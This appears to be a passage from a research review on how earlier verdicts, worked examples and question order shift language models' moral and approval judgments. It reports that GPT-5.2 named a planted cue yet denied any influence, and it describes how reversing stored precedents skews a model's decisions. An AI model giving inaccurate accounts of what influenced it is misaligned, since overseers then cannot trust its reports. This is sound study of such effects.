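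This is a strong objection to treating the basic shift as dissonance, but a shift after both kinds of essay doesn't show that the shifts are equally large, and consistency-seeking predicts a larger one after the model's own essay. Cummins and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, which the original argument relies on most. Their claim that models don't meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour in the latitude experiment. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critique's evidence. They add that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient.

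The effect of choice can also be explained without assuming that the model is protecting a commitment. Someone who chooses to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who is ordered to. A model that uses the conversation as evidence of the assistant's opinions should therefore learn more from a chosen essay, as the in-context learning explanation predicts. Some psychologists explain the human effect similarly, through self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their actions, without any need for discomfort.

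A possible test is to describe a stranger who wrote the same essay, either by choice or under orders, and ask the model what the stranger thinks of Putin. If choice changes the model's estimate of the stranger's opinion by about as much as it changes the model's own stated opinion, inferring the writer's opinion from the essay could account for the whole effect.

### Contradictions across separate prompts

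If models had stable moral principles, their answers would agree with little need to match earlier ones. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models' answers agree by asking about the same situation in several ways, each time in a separate prompt. In one of their four situations, a woman with dementia keeps asking where her dead husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store.

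For each situation, they wrote three prompts suited to each of three ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their outcomes, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The prompts contained no theory names and no instructions to adopt a theory. One deontology prompt, for example, combined the claim that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth with the question "Is this morally correct?"

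The researchers gave the 36 prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With help from Google's Gemini, they translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between the three answers in each set. The highest rate of contradiction, 78%, was for the dementia case under deontology and came from only nine pairs of answers, seven of which were contradictory. The paper gives overall averages of 25% for deontology, 22% for utilitarianism and 14% for virtue ethics, but its figures for the individual situations average 25%, 19% and 8%.

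Some of the contradictions are also debatable. In the dementia case, one prompt asked whether the lie was correct and another asked whether telling the truth was. Llama hedged both times, writing that the answer depended on motives and consequences in one reply and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. The researchers counted this as a conflict because they distinguished considering consequences from having an obligation to weigh them, but many readers would see the replies as two versions of the same answer.

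Asking a model questions in separate prompts can show that its principles change with the wording. An earlier verdict can more easily influence a later one when those principles are unstable. But separate prompts can't show whether a model seeks consistency, because the model can't see its earlier answers.

Asking the same three questions in one conversation would be a better test. If the model seeks consistency with its own answers, contradictions should become rarer, and the drop should be smaller when the earlier answers are attributed to someone else. If the drop were the same in both conditions, the model would be using the earlier answers without treating them as its own commitments.

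### When carry-over is correct

Many moral philosophers would call some of an earlier verdict's influence a duty, even though it has looked like a flaw so far. Moral judgments are supposed to be universalizable, meaning that a judgment about one case commits the judge to the same judgment about any other case that has no morally relevant difference. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the major ethical theories all require some form of consistency across equivalent situations. A model that condemns one act and then excuses an equivalent one has misjudged at least one of them, and its earlier verdict can help it detect the mistake.

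The defence works only if the cases are alike in the relevant respects. An experimenter can check this in three steps:

1. Ask for the reason behind the first verdict before the second case appears.
2. Check whether the facts that the reason depends on are also present in the second case.
3. Look for a difference that would justify another verdict, and ask whether the judge would accept that difference if the cases came in the opposite order.

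Carry-over is legitimate if the reason applies and no such difference exists. Asking for the reason first matters because people, and perhaps models, can adopt a principle to fit verdicts they have already given, as the philosophers in the 2012 trolley study seemed to do.

A well-known variant of Switch called Loop is a hard case for a model that has rejected Push and approved of Switch. The side track curves back to rejoin the main track, so a diverted trolley would hit the five people from the other side if it didn't first hit a worker on the side track, whose body stops it. Loop looks almost exactly like Switch, with some extra track beyond the worker, but the five survive only because the trolley hits someone, as in Push.

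If the model rejected Push because it uses a person's body as a tool, the same reason seems to forbid diverting the trolley in Loop. If it objected to physically attacking someone, that reason doesn't apply to Loop, and the model should approve of diverting the trolley as it did in Switch. The verdicts alone don't determine whether Loop is more like Push or Switch. Even the stated reason may not be enough, since people disagree about whether the bystander in Loop uses the worker or just takes advantage of where the worker is standing.

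The norm of treating like cases alike also doesn't determine which verdict should change. It can justify making the verdicts match, but not letting the order of the cases decide what they are. For example, a model might say "no" to both cases when Push comes first and "yes" to both when Switch comes first. It would be consistent within each conversation but give opposite advice to two users who asked the same questions in a different order.

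A fair-minded judge may also conclude that the earlier verdict was wrong. An experimenter could therefore ask about Push again after Switch. The model should sometimes revise its first answer if it is reasoning about how similar the cases are, but rarely if it is trying to agree with that answer.

### What consistency-seeking predicts

If consistency-seeking explains the shift, the model's own "no" to Push should lower approval of Switch more than an identical "no" from a user or a stranger. Deleting the verdict after the model has given it should remove the effect, even if the story stays in the prompt. Telling the model that someone else inserted the answer should weaken the effect. An answer the model seemed to choose freely should have more influence than one it was told to give.

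If this explanation is right, the later verdict should match the earlier one in meaning, even when the wording differs. After answering "no" to Push, a model should more often answer "yes" when asked whether diverting the trolley is wrong. The shift should be larger when the model accepts that the two cases are alike, and a "no" to an unrelated question about code or meals should have no effect.

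If a model tries to agree with its own earlier answers, its judgments should almost always move towards the earlier verdict. Another explanation would be needed for contrast, as in the lifeboat cases, where a killing looked worse after a fairer one. When two verdicts conflict, the model should change the one it holds less firmly. If it is nearly certain about Switch, it should keep approving of the diversion and look for a difference between the cases.

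If a model is trying to agree with its earlier answers, its explanations should sometimes refer to those answers or defend a distinction that makes the earlier and current verdicts compatible. Post-trained models should show the effect more than models without post-training. If the effect requires a model to recognize its own text, very small models should show little of it.

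## What happens when the earlier verdicts are supplied

If a "no" to Push lowers a model's approval of Switch, an experimenter can change the "no" to "yes" and see whether approval rises instead. Approval should rise if the effect comes from in-context learning, but fall with either verdict if it comes from priming by the story. Several experiments have supplied verdicts in both directions, but none used Push and Switch, and some concern stereotypes or refunds rather than moral dilemmas.

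### Matched cues in both directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested models from five families: DeepSeek, GPT-5.2, Grok, Llama and Qwen. They ran each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with a matched cue towards option B. The choices came from three sources:

- **Triage** asks which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The groups have one to ten members and differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness.
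- **BBQ** tells an ambiguous story and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. It measures social bias, so it is only a neighbour of moral judgment.
- **DailyDilemmas** contains everyday moral choices, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. Here the cues favoured a value, such as courage, instead of a group.

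Five of the seven cues were single sentences in the user's message, such as a statement of the user's own preference or a claim about a survey. The sixth was an instruction to play a member of the favoured group. The seventh, the few-shot cue, consisted of three worked examples. In triage, these were written as earlier chat turns with scripted answers under the model's label, and each scripted answer saved the favoured group even though it was the smaller one.

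The cues shifted the rates by an average of 15.0 percentage points in triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas, ignoring direction. Sampling noise explains little of this, since the rates moved by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points when the researchers reran the prompts without cues.

The few-shot cue alone shifted triage choices by 21.1 points, more than any other cue. This table compares it with the five single-sentence cues. Shift sizes are in log-odds and again ignore direction. A backfire is a statistically significant shift away from the option the cue favours.

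| Cue | Size, triage | Size, BBQ | Backfires, triage | Backfires, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 1.51 | 1.25 | 9% | 0% |
| "A helpful assistant would favour..." | 1.08 | 1.24 | 31% | 14% |
| Emotional appeal | 1.11 | 1.23 | 8% | 21% |
| User's preference | 1.11 | 0.71 | 10% | 8% |
| Survey | 0.70 | 0.87 | 31% | 2% |
| Hearsay | 0.53 | 0.70 | 38% | 21% |

Every significant few-shot shift on BBQ went towards the examples' verdicts, as did 91% of those in triage. The in-context learning explanation predicts this pattern. Repeating a response word can't explain the BBQ result, because the models answered "A" or "B" and the researchers randomized which letter stood for the favoured group in each example.

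Reversing the verdicts in the triage examples also changed the facts of those cases, though. The favoured group was always the smaller one, so changing whether the examples favoured the young or the old also changed which group was smaller.

The few-shot cue had less effect in DailyDilemmas than in triage. The strongest cues in DailyDilemmas were emotional appeals and the user's preferences. Its options don't name the values behind them, so to use the examples, a model has to detect that three different stories all ended with, for example, the honest choice, and then identify the honest option in the new story.

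### Reasoning strengthens the examples

Blandfort and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off and on. Llama has no such switch, so they prompted it to think step by step. Reasoning increased the few-shot effect by 223% in triage and 251% on BBQ. It reduced the effects of cues that apply social pressure (emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play) by 65% on average in triage and by 5% to 26% on BBQ.

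The triage average of 1.51 gives equal weight to results with and without reasoning. If the 223% compares simple averages, the few-shot effect was therefore about 0.7 without reasoning and 2.3 with it. Those effects would move a choice from 50% to 67% without reasoning and to 91% with it.

This is hard to explain if the examples only make some ideas more active. In Shaw and colleagues' distractor experiments, reasoning reduced the effect of irrelevant text, so it would probably reduce other priming too. If the model instead treats the examples as evidence about how to answer, reasoning gives it a chance to work out what they have in common.

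The models' written reasoning often shows them finding a pattern in the examples and following it. After examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a hypothesis that would give right-handedness a higher value. DeepSeek inferred from another set that the task puts rich people before poor people, and answered accordingly. In some cases a model noted that the examples were biased towards the young and copied the bias anyway.

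Models also inferred the wrong rule. Given examples about gender, some concluded that they should choose the option that saves fewer people. Every example fit that rule because the favoured group was always the smaller one.

A mistake of this kind may explain an odd result for GPT-5.2 when run without reasoning. In choices between rich and poor people, it saved the rich 15% of the time with no cue. Examples that favoured the rich raised this to 48%, but examples that favoured the poor also raised it, to 40%. Each group was the larger one equally often, so a model that chose only by group size would save the rich half the time, whether it chose the larger group or the smaller. Both sets of examples may have led the model to choose more by group size and less by wealth. Examples in which the favoured group is sometimes larger would test this.

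There are other possible reasons why the examples had more effect with reasoning on. Models saved the larger group in 97% of triage conditions with reasoning, compared with 82% without it. Three examples that save the smaller group are therefore more unexpected with reasoning on, and unexpected examples should have more influence under both error-driven priming and in-context learning. The scripted triage answers also appeared under the model's own label, so consistency-seeking could contribute. But the reasoning that Blandfort and colleagues describe is about the task's hidden rule, not about keeping to an earlier answer.

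Missing answers also make part of the triage figure less secure. When Qwen reasoned about triage with examples in the prompt, it gave no valid answer 15% of the time after examples that favoured the poor and 61% of the time after examples that favoured the rich. Blandfort and colleagues calculated the rates from the valid answers only.

### Backfires and denials

Across all the cues, 17.7% of significant effects in triage were backfires, compared with 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The backfires were concentrated in certain models. Without reasoning, about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects in triage and on BBQ were backfires, while DeepSeek had almost none.

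In triage, models often cited fairness to explain a backfire. For example, one model saved nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans to avoid nationalistic bias. A model may overcorrect when it treats a survey or a rumour as an attempt to make it discriminate. Examples seem to cause this less often, perhaps because they contain no explicit request.

Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their decision and whether it had done so. Another model classified the replies. In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model named the cue but denied any effect. In one reply, GPT-5.2 quoted a remark that people tend to prefer saving the elderly, and said it had chosen the other group only because that saved three people instead of two.

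All but 100 of these trials used GPT-5.2. The other 100 used DeepSeek, and 92% of its answers included an admission that the cue had affected its choice.

A backfire is a change in how often a model makes a choice over many trials, so the 78% is not the share of denials that were false. If a cue lowers a rate from 50% to 40%, most individual choices would have been the same without it, and a denial is correct for those. For example, GPT-5.2 might well have saved three people over two with no cue.

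The denials show that self-reports measure influence poorly. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 denied any effect in 75% of trials from backfire conditions, where its choices had moved away from the cue, but in only 21% of trials from conditions where they had moved towards it. The model may take "affected" to mean "persuaded". Asking a model whether Push changed its answer to Switch can show that it noticed Push, but finding out whether Push changed the answer requires a baseline from trials without Push.

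This evidence is mostly about single-sentence cues. The few-shot cue accounts for only about 200 of GPT-5.2's 2,700 backfire trials in triage.

### Learning a format or a standard

Worked examples can teach a model what an answer looks like (its format) or which considerations should decide it (its standard). *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) includes a comparison that helps separate the two. The paper is mainly about a training method, but the researchers also gave the small Gemma-4 4B, without that training, four examples in the prompt. These were either picked at random from the same collection or chosen to target a particular weakness.

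They used two tests. In the first, the model judged ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice with the options in both orders, and a flip meant that the verdict changed with the order. In the second, it read personal conflicts from an online advice collection called ELEPHANT, each told from both sides, and the researchers counted how often it sided with the narrator both times. The targeted examples were different for the two tests. These are the results, along with some side effects:

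| Measure | No examples | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Clear scenarios called irresolvable (of 587) | 5 | 103 | 32 |

Either kind of example removed most of the flips and nearly all of the indirect advice. The model seems to have learned from any four examples to answer directly, and a model that commits to an answer is less likely to switch when the options change order. The model sided with the narrator less often only when the examples showed it how to handle that tendency. With random examples, it sided with the narrator slightly more often than before.

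If a model flips its verdicts less often after a few exemplars, that is weak evidence that it has adopted the moral view behind them. Likewise, if its verdicts on Switch become steadier when the prompt includes a verdict on Push, it may only have learned to answer "yes" or "no" without hedging.

The separation isn't complete, because flips and siding with the narrator were measured on different sets of cases. Random examples also raised the flip rate from 1.2% to 4.4% in scenarios with a clear answer, so they don't steady every kind of judgment. Repeating the narrator test with the verdicts in the targeted examples reversed would show whether the verdicts caused the improvement or the choice of stories was enough.

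Both kinds of example also had drawbacks, making the small model much more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem and more likely to call a clear case irresolvable. The framing figures are uncertain because the small model scored its own replies. When a larger model scored the replies given without examples, it marked 54.3% as accepting the user's framing, ten times as many as the small model did.

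### Precedents in place of rules

Some researchers supply earlier verdicts on purpose, much as courts use precedents to guide new decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, proposed this for decisions that depend on a community's norms, such as whether to remove a comment from a Reddit forum or how toxic a post is. Written guidelines often leave out what members take for granted, and past decisions can fill those gaps.

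One method uses software to find the 15 past cases most similar to the new one. A language model then classifies each case separately, given its recorded decision, as a good precedent or not. The most common decision among the good precedents becomes the verdict. With GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy in matching the communities' actual decisions was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points higher than when the model was given written rules, in four of the five communities tested. The difference in the fifth could be due to chance.

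The vote produces the verdict here, so the results don't show how precedents shift a model's own judgment. Chen and Zhang examined that question with people, who chose precedents and then gave their own verdicts without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had clearly outperformed written rules, these free verdicts did not clearly outperform them. It seems people who read relevant precedents don't always follow them.

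*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a related use in courts, where a model trained on past cases and their outcomes would check whether a judge's new ruling fits the trend. This is only a proposal, and it would put the precedents in the model's training data instead of its prompt.

### Separating the verdict from the facts

A precedent gives a model both the facts of a case and its verdict. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their models decided refund requests and insurance claims under written rules. These tasks are very different from moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, but the design is the clearest test of whether a supplied verdict determines the direction in which a model's judgments shift.

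In one case, a customer wants a refund for a computer game after an update removed the advertised co-op mode. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The rules guarantee a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leave other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw three similar past requests before deciding. When all three were marked "DENY", it approved the new request in none of six attempts. When the same three were marked "APPROVE", it approved the new request all six times.

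Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek. Each had two sets of three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. The facts supported approval in one set and denial in the other. The researchers showed each set with every verdict recorded as "APPROVE", with every verdict recorded as "DENY", and with no verdicts. This is how often DeepSeek approved the new request:

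| Recorded verdicts | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "APPROVE" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "DENY" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded verdicts from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average, and by 32.7 points in another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Because the facts stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the verdict itself can set the direction of the shift.

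The facts of the past cases worked in the opposite direction, through a contrast effect like the one in the lifeboat study. When the prompt gave no verdicts, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after ones that deserved denial. Three hours of play may look excessive after three cases in which the customer played for less than two.

DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it was shown no past cases, but only 44.1% after it was shown three that deserved approval and had received it. The verdicts raised the approval rate, but the facts of those cases lowered it by more.

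If dilemmas behave in the same way, adding Push with the verdict "no" could affect Switch in two opposite ways. The verdict would lower approval of Switch, while the story would raise it by making the diversion look mild in comparison. If approval didn't change in an experiment, the two effects might have cancelled out. Detecting them would also require testing Push without a verdict and with the opposite verdict.

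The effect of the facts is a problem for a simple version of the in-context learning explanation, in which a case without a verdict should have little influence. One possible explanation is priming, in which good cases simply raise the standard for the next one. But DeepSeek may instead have inferred from the past cases what a successful request needs, and that the new one lacked it. Yao and colleagues call this discriminative inference and point out that it can be a sensible way to read precedents.

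In many cases, the facts moved the model away from the answer that people thought was right, so the effect isn't just a correction of lenient decisions. Three annotators read 40 of the requests and agreed on the right answer for 39. The facts shifted DeepSeek's approval by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny.

### When a supplied verdict carries over

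The effect of the verdicts depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. In another run, Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases modelled on a different request under the same policy. Changing the verdicts in these cases shifted approval by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 when the cases were near-copies of the request. The difference in approval due to the facts shrank much less, from 29.0 points to 22.3.

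DeepSeek seems to have applied each verdict mainly to requests that closely resembled the one already decided. If it had inferred from the verdicts that this refund desk is generous, it should have been more generous to other requests as well. This pattern still fits in-context learning if the model learns a narrow rule. It also fits a policy of treating like cases alike, which a model could follow regardless of who decided the earlier case.

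The verdict effect did not clearly depend on the source of the verdicts. On policies invented for the study, it was 43.4 points when the past cases came in a user's message, 46.3 when they came in the assistant's turn and 40.8 when a lookup tool returned them. These differences could be due to chance. The cases in the assistant's turn were database records, so this is a weak test of whether a model favours its own verdicts.

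In a smaller run that came closer to that test, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases itself before the close call. It approved the close call 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. That difference is within chance, and a tendency toward consistency would have produced the opposite. The earlier cases weren't near-copies of the new request, so the model may not have treated them as calling for the same verdict.

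Reasoning increased the effect of the verdicts in triage but reduced it on the invented policies, from 55.1 points to 37.5. One likely reason is that the policy prompts contained written rules, which reasoning could help the model apply. The triage and BBQ prompts stated no rule, so a model looking for one could only infer it from the examples. Reasoning also lowered approval of the policies from 54.4% to 25.0% when the prompt included no past cases, which may account for part of the difference.

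Moral dilemmas are more like triage than refunds in that they seldom come with written rules. Stating a principle in the prompt, such as "never use a person merely as a means", might therefore make a reasoning model rely less on the verdicts in its examples.

Because earlier verdicts strongly influence the model, one wrong record in a company's stored decisions can cause more wrong decisions. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored verdicts at random, which shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 18.3 points toward the errors. When they reversed the verdicts on the cases the search was most likely to find, the shift was 40.2 points.

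The researchers then had a model decide each past case again, without seeing the stored verdict, before they showed the case to DeepSeek. This reduced the shift to less than 10 points for both random and targeted errors. The result missed the target they had set in advance, but their planned measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. Leaving out the verdicts altogether worked about as well against random errors, with a remaining shift of 2.9 points, but less well against targeted errors, with a remaining shift of 16.7 points.

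## What happens when a model judges many cases in a row

When a company runs a queue of items through one conversation, each verdict becomes part of the input for the next. A small shift after one case would matter far more if it grew with every case added, because the model would then be much more biased when judging the fiftieth item than the second.

### Reversing the order of two questions

The most direct test would be to ask a model about Push and then Switch in half of the conversations, and in the reverse order in the other half. Psychologists have often done this with people, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* did it with pairs of legal cases. No published study seems to have done it with a language model and the trolley cases.

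The result of such a test is hard to predict. Yuan and colleagues note that people often see a bad deed as less severe after a worse one, which would make Switch look better after Push. But in most experiments on people, Switch looked worse after Push. Wasson and colleagues say it is also unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to how a moral question is presented.

The nearest substitutes are pairs of survey questions. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second, so each man's rating was closer to the other's when he came second.

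Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys, asking each pair in both orders. Kang inserted each possible first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then recorded the model's probabilities for each answer to the next question. Kang averaged the two results, with more weight on the one that followed the first answer the model was more likely to give.

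In 14 of the 18 pairs, changing the order of the questions shifted the answers to at least one of them by more than ten percentage points. In one pair, the probability of "yes" to one question was under 1% when that question came first and over 99% when it came second.

However, the model assigned more than 99% probability to most of its answers in 17 of the pairs, so these probabilities don't resemble the spread of opinion in a poll. The answer labels also mattered. In one pair, the shifts for the two questions totaled 156 points, but only 5 when Kang swapped the "A" and "B" labels. A test with Push and Switch would need to swap the labels too, because otherwise a preference for one letter could look like an effect of the earlier dilemma.

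### One earlier answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a single earlier answer. The experiment used 120 topics, such as chess, with six yes/no questions about each. A model saw one question with a scripted "Yes" or "No" labeled as its own answer, then answered another question about the same topic. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the next answer.

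Changing it moved the probability of "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 18 of the 19 post-trained models, and by 71 points in the other, which has only 0.6 billion weights. The direction is more surprising. In 15 of the 19, most pairs of questions showed movement away from the earlier answer, so that a "yes" made the next "yes" less likely. Three models were also available without post-training, and they mostly moved towards it:

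| Model | Pairs moving towards the earlier answer, without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% |

A consistent judge would show some movement away. Someone who says chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Post-training may have made the models better at noticing such conflicts.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the direction also depended on the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of a conversation. The model in Kang's study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, moved towards its earlier answer in 12% of pairs when the prompt instructed it to answer as a survey respondent and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant, even though the questions meant the same thing in both conditions.

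Armstrong also found that the effect depends on one pattern of internal activity that the models use across all topics. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect in any model. So the models seem to keep a general record of having said "yes" or "no", and the next question determines which way that record shifts the answer. This resembles response priming more than a comparison of two cases, but none of the questions was a moral dilemma, which might call for more comparison.

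### From five earlier cases to fifty

The largest study of longer sequences is Temkit's, with 84,088 calls to twelve models. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each domain had 21 test items, some clear-cut and some borderline.

A model judged each item on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with scripted answers. The answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit repeated every condition ten times. This is how much more often the models answered "yes" than they did with no history:

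| Earlier answers | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 points |
| Half "yes", half "no" | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points |

All three histories made "yes" more common. Temkit describes the overall drift as towards "no", but the study's scoring formula, measured probabilities and sample replies all indicate a drift towards "yes". For example, GPT-4.1 Nano judged a rude comment about a "dumbest idea" inappropriate ten times out of ten when the comment appeared alone, but appropriate ten times out of ten when it followed ten items with mostly "no" answers.

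The main result is an average shift of about five points. That figure combines scores for "no" after the first two kinds of history with scores for "yes" after the third, so the opposite signs partly cancel. If the change in "yes" is used throughout, the average is about nine points. The model's usual verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the comparisons.

Temkit also reports that mostly-"no" histories changed verdicts more than mostly-"yes" ones. The average change per item, ignoring direction, was 16.9 points after mostly-"no" histories and 11.1 after mostly-"yes" ones. But on average, mostly-"no" histories made "no" verdicts less common.

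This looks like a contrast effect. Compared with the balanced history, the mostly-"yes" history lowered "yes" answers by about five points, and the mostly-"no" history raised them by about one. The scripted verdicts were accurate, so the mostly-"no" history consisted mostly of terrible code, abusive comments and unhealthy meals. A mediocre item may look good after those. Yao and colleagues found the same contrast with refund requests. Temkit's histories always changed the facts and the verdicts together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

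Contrast doesn't explain why "yes" also rose after a mostly-"yes" history. Part of the change seems to come from having any history of judgments. Temkit tested this on the code items by replacing fifty balanced judgments with fifty factual questions, such as the capital of France. The size of the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a longer conversation alone explains only part of the change, at least in these two models. But the factual answers weren't "yes" or "no", so the earlier judgments might matter because they are judgments or only because they repeat those words.

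A rise in "yes" answers also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more lenient. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) attributes models' bias toward "yes" or "no" on moral dilemmas to the form of the question, not to a change in moral judgment. Temkit asked whether code should be rejected, so that "yes" expressed disapproval, but 21 items were too few to show whether the word or its meaning mattered more.

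### Which verdicts shift most

Temkit expressed the size of the shifts as *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The value of *d* was −0.36 for the items a model answered least consistently when asked about each one alone ten times, and −0.15 for items it always answered the same way. The minus signs come from the scoring formula. The average shifts were 13.5 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively, but both figures come from the combined score and probably understate the change.

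The same change in log-odds moves a probability most when it starts near 50%. A model that is unsure about Switch should therefore shift more after other dilemmas than Himmelreich's models would, even if it is no more suggestible than they are.

The items had little to do with ethics, apart from some of the comments. Content moderation, the closest of the three domains to moral judgment, had an average score of 3.1 points, compared with 11.1 for code. The moderation result might be due to chance because there were few comments.

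The overall effect size also depends on how one counts the 7% of replies that software couldn't classify as "yes" or "no". Across the whole study, *d* was −0.17. It would have been −0.025 if every unclassified reply had gone against the effect, and −0.32 if every one had gone with it.

The main experiment used scripted answers, but Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their own earlier answers left in place. When good and bad items were mixed, the average score differed by 11.6 points from the score in separate conversations, about as much as after a scripted balanced history. When the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, the difference was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

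In the sorted batches, "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. The later items deserved a "no", and the answers differed little from those given in separate conversations, which suggests that the models were mostly responding to the items. Temkit suggests instead that the models were reinforcing their own pattern of answers.

### Why fifty cases have no more effect than five

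In the main experiment, the length of the history made almost no difference to the size of the shift. The correlation between the two was close to zero overall and stayed between -0.06 and 0.06 for each kind of history.

That is a problem for the idea that each earlier case adds evidence about how to answer. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the same diminishing returns as in the earlier illustrations, fifty cases should add √10, or about 3.2, times as much to the log-odds as five. If five cases raised an answer from 50% to 62%, fifty would raise it to 83%. An experiment of this size should have detected that difference.

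There are at least three ways to reconcile the flat curve with in-context learning, all of them untested:

- **The verdicts carried little evidence.** The earlier items were clear-cut and the verdicts on them were correct. Almost any reviewer would reject code with an obvious security hole, so a "no" reveals nothing about how strict this reviewer is. The history does reveal the form of the task, and five cases may be enough for that.
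- **The returns diminish faster.** If α in the formula is 0.9 instead of 0.5, fifty cases add only 1.26 times as much as five. The answer would then rise from 62% to 65%, which is easy to miss.
- **Most answers had little room to move.** About 88% of the comparisons involved items that a model had always answered the same way on its own. A growing change in log-odds could remain invisible in counts of ten answers.

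An experimenter could test whether the verdicts carried little evidence by using borderline cases, judging all of them harshly or all of them leniently, and comparing histories of five and fifty cases. If the shift were still no larger with fifty, the in-context learning explanation would be even less plausible. Testing histories of one to four cases would also help, because most of the change may happen there and Temkit didn't test them.

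One result hints that the effect of earlier cases grows with their number. Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly in two models on the code items. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 13 points higher after fifty mostly-"yes" cases than after five, but only 4 points higher after fifty mostly-"no" cases than after five. The gap between the two histories therefore moved nine points in the direction expected if evidence from earlier cases accumulates. GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear growth.

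Temkit also concluded that the position of the earlier verdicts doesn't matter. Two models judged code after fifty cases. Five of these had mostly "no" verdicts and were placed at the start, at the end, or throughout the sequence, while the other 45 were balanced. The shifts were 36, 39 and 38 points, respectively.

But the same two models shifted by an average of about 38 points after fifty balanced cases with no such block. The five cases seem to have added almost nothing wherever they were placed, so this experiment had little chance of finding an effect of position and can't show whether the latest verdict counts more than an older one.

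### Patients judged together or one question at a time

A study can also check for sequence effects by repeating its questions in separate conversations. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) did this with moral questions about medicine. In its scenarios, two patients need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney, and one has harmed their own health by drinking, taking drugs, smoking or eating badly. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour, for the illness and for going without treatment. They also chose which patient should be treated, or left the choice to chance.

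The researchers tested twelve models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 19 configurations. Each conversation represented one study participant and kept the earlier questions and answers. On average, the models rated responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the treatment to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random.

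Hosseini and colleagues then asked all the models each question in isolation. They describe the results as "qualitatively unchanged", so the models' main disagreement with people doesn't depend on earlier answers in the conversation. This is the best evidence so far that a model's broad moral position can stay the same when questions are asked separately instead of in sequence.

It is weaker evidence about individual verdicts, because the overall pattern could stay the same while some ratings moved by a few tenths of a point. Many models also gave the same answer in most of their trials, so a modest influence would be hard to detect. The questions also differed in kind. A high rating for responsibility doesn't require a model to refuse treatment, whereas a verdict on one trolley case might seem to require a particular verdict on another.

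Outside ethics, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had three models score a summary of a new business on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or all in one prompt. Many of the scores differed between the two setups, mostly by small to moderate amounts, but GPT-4o's score for the summary's structure changed a lot.

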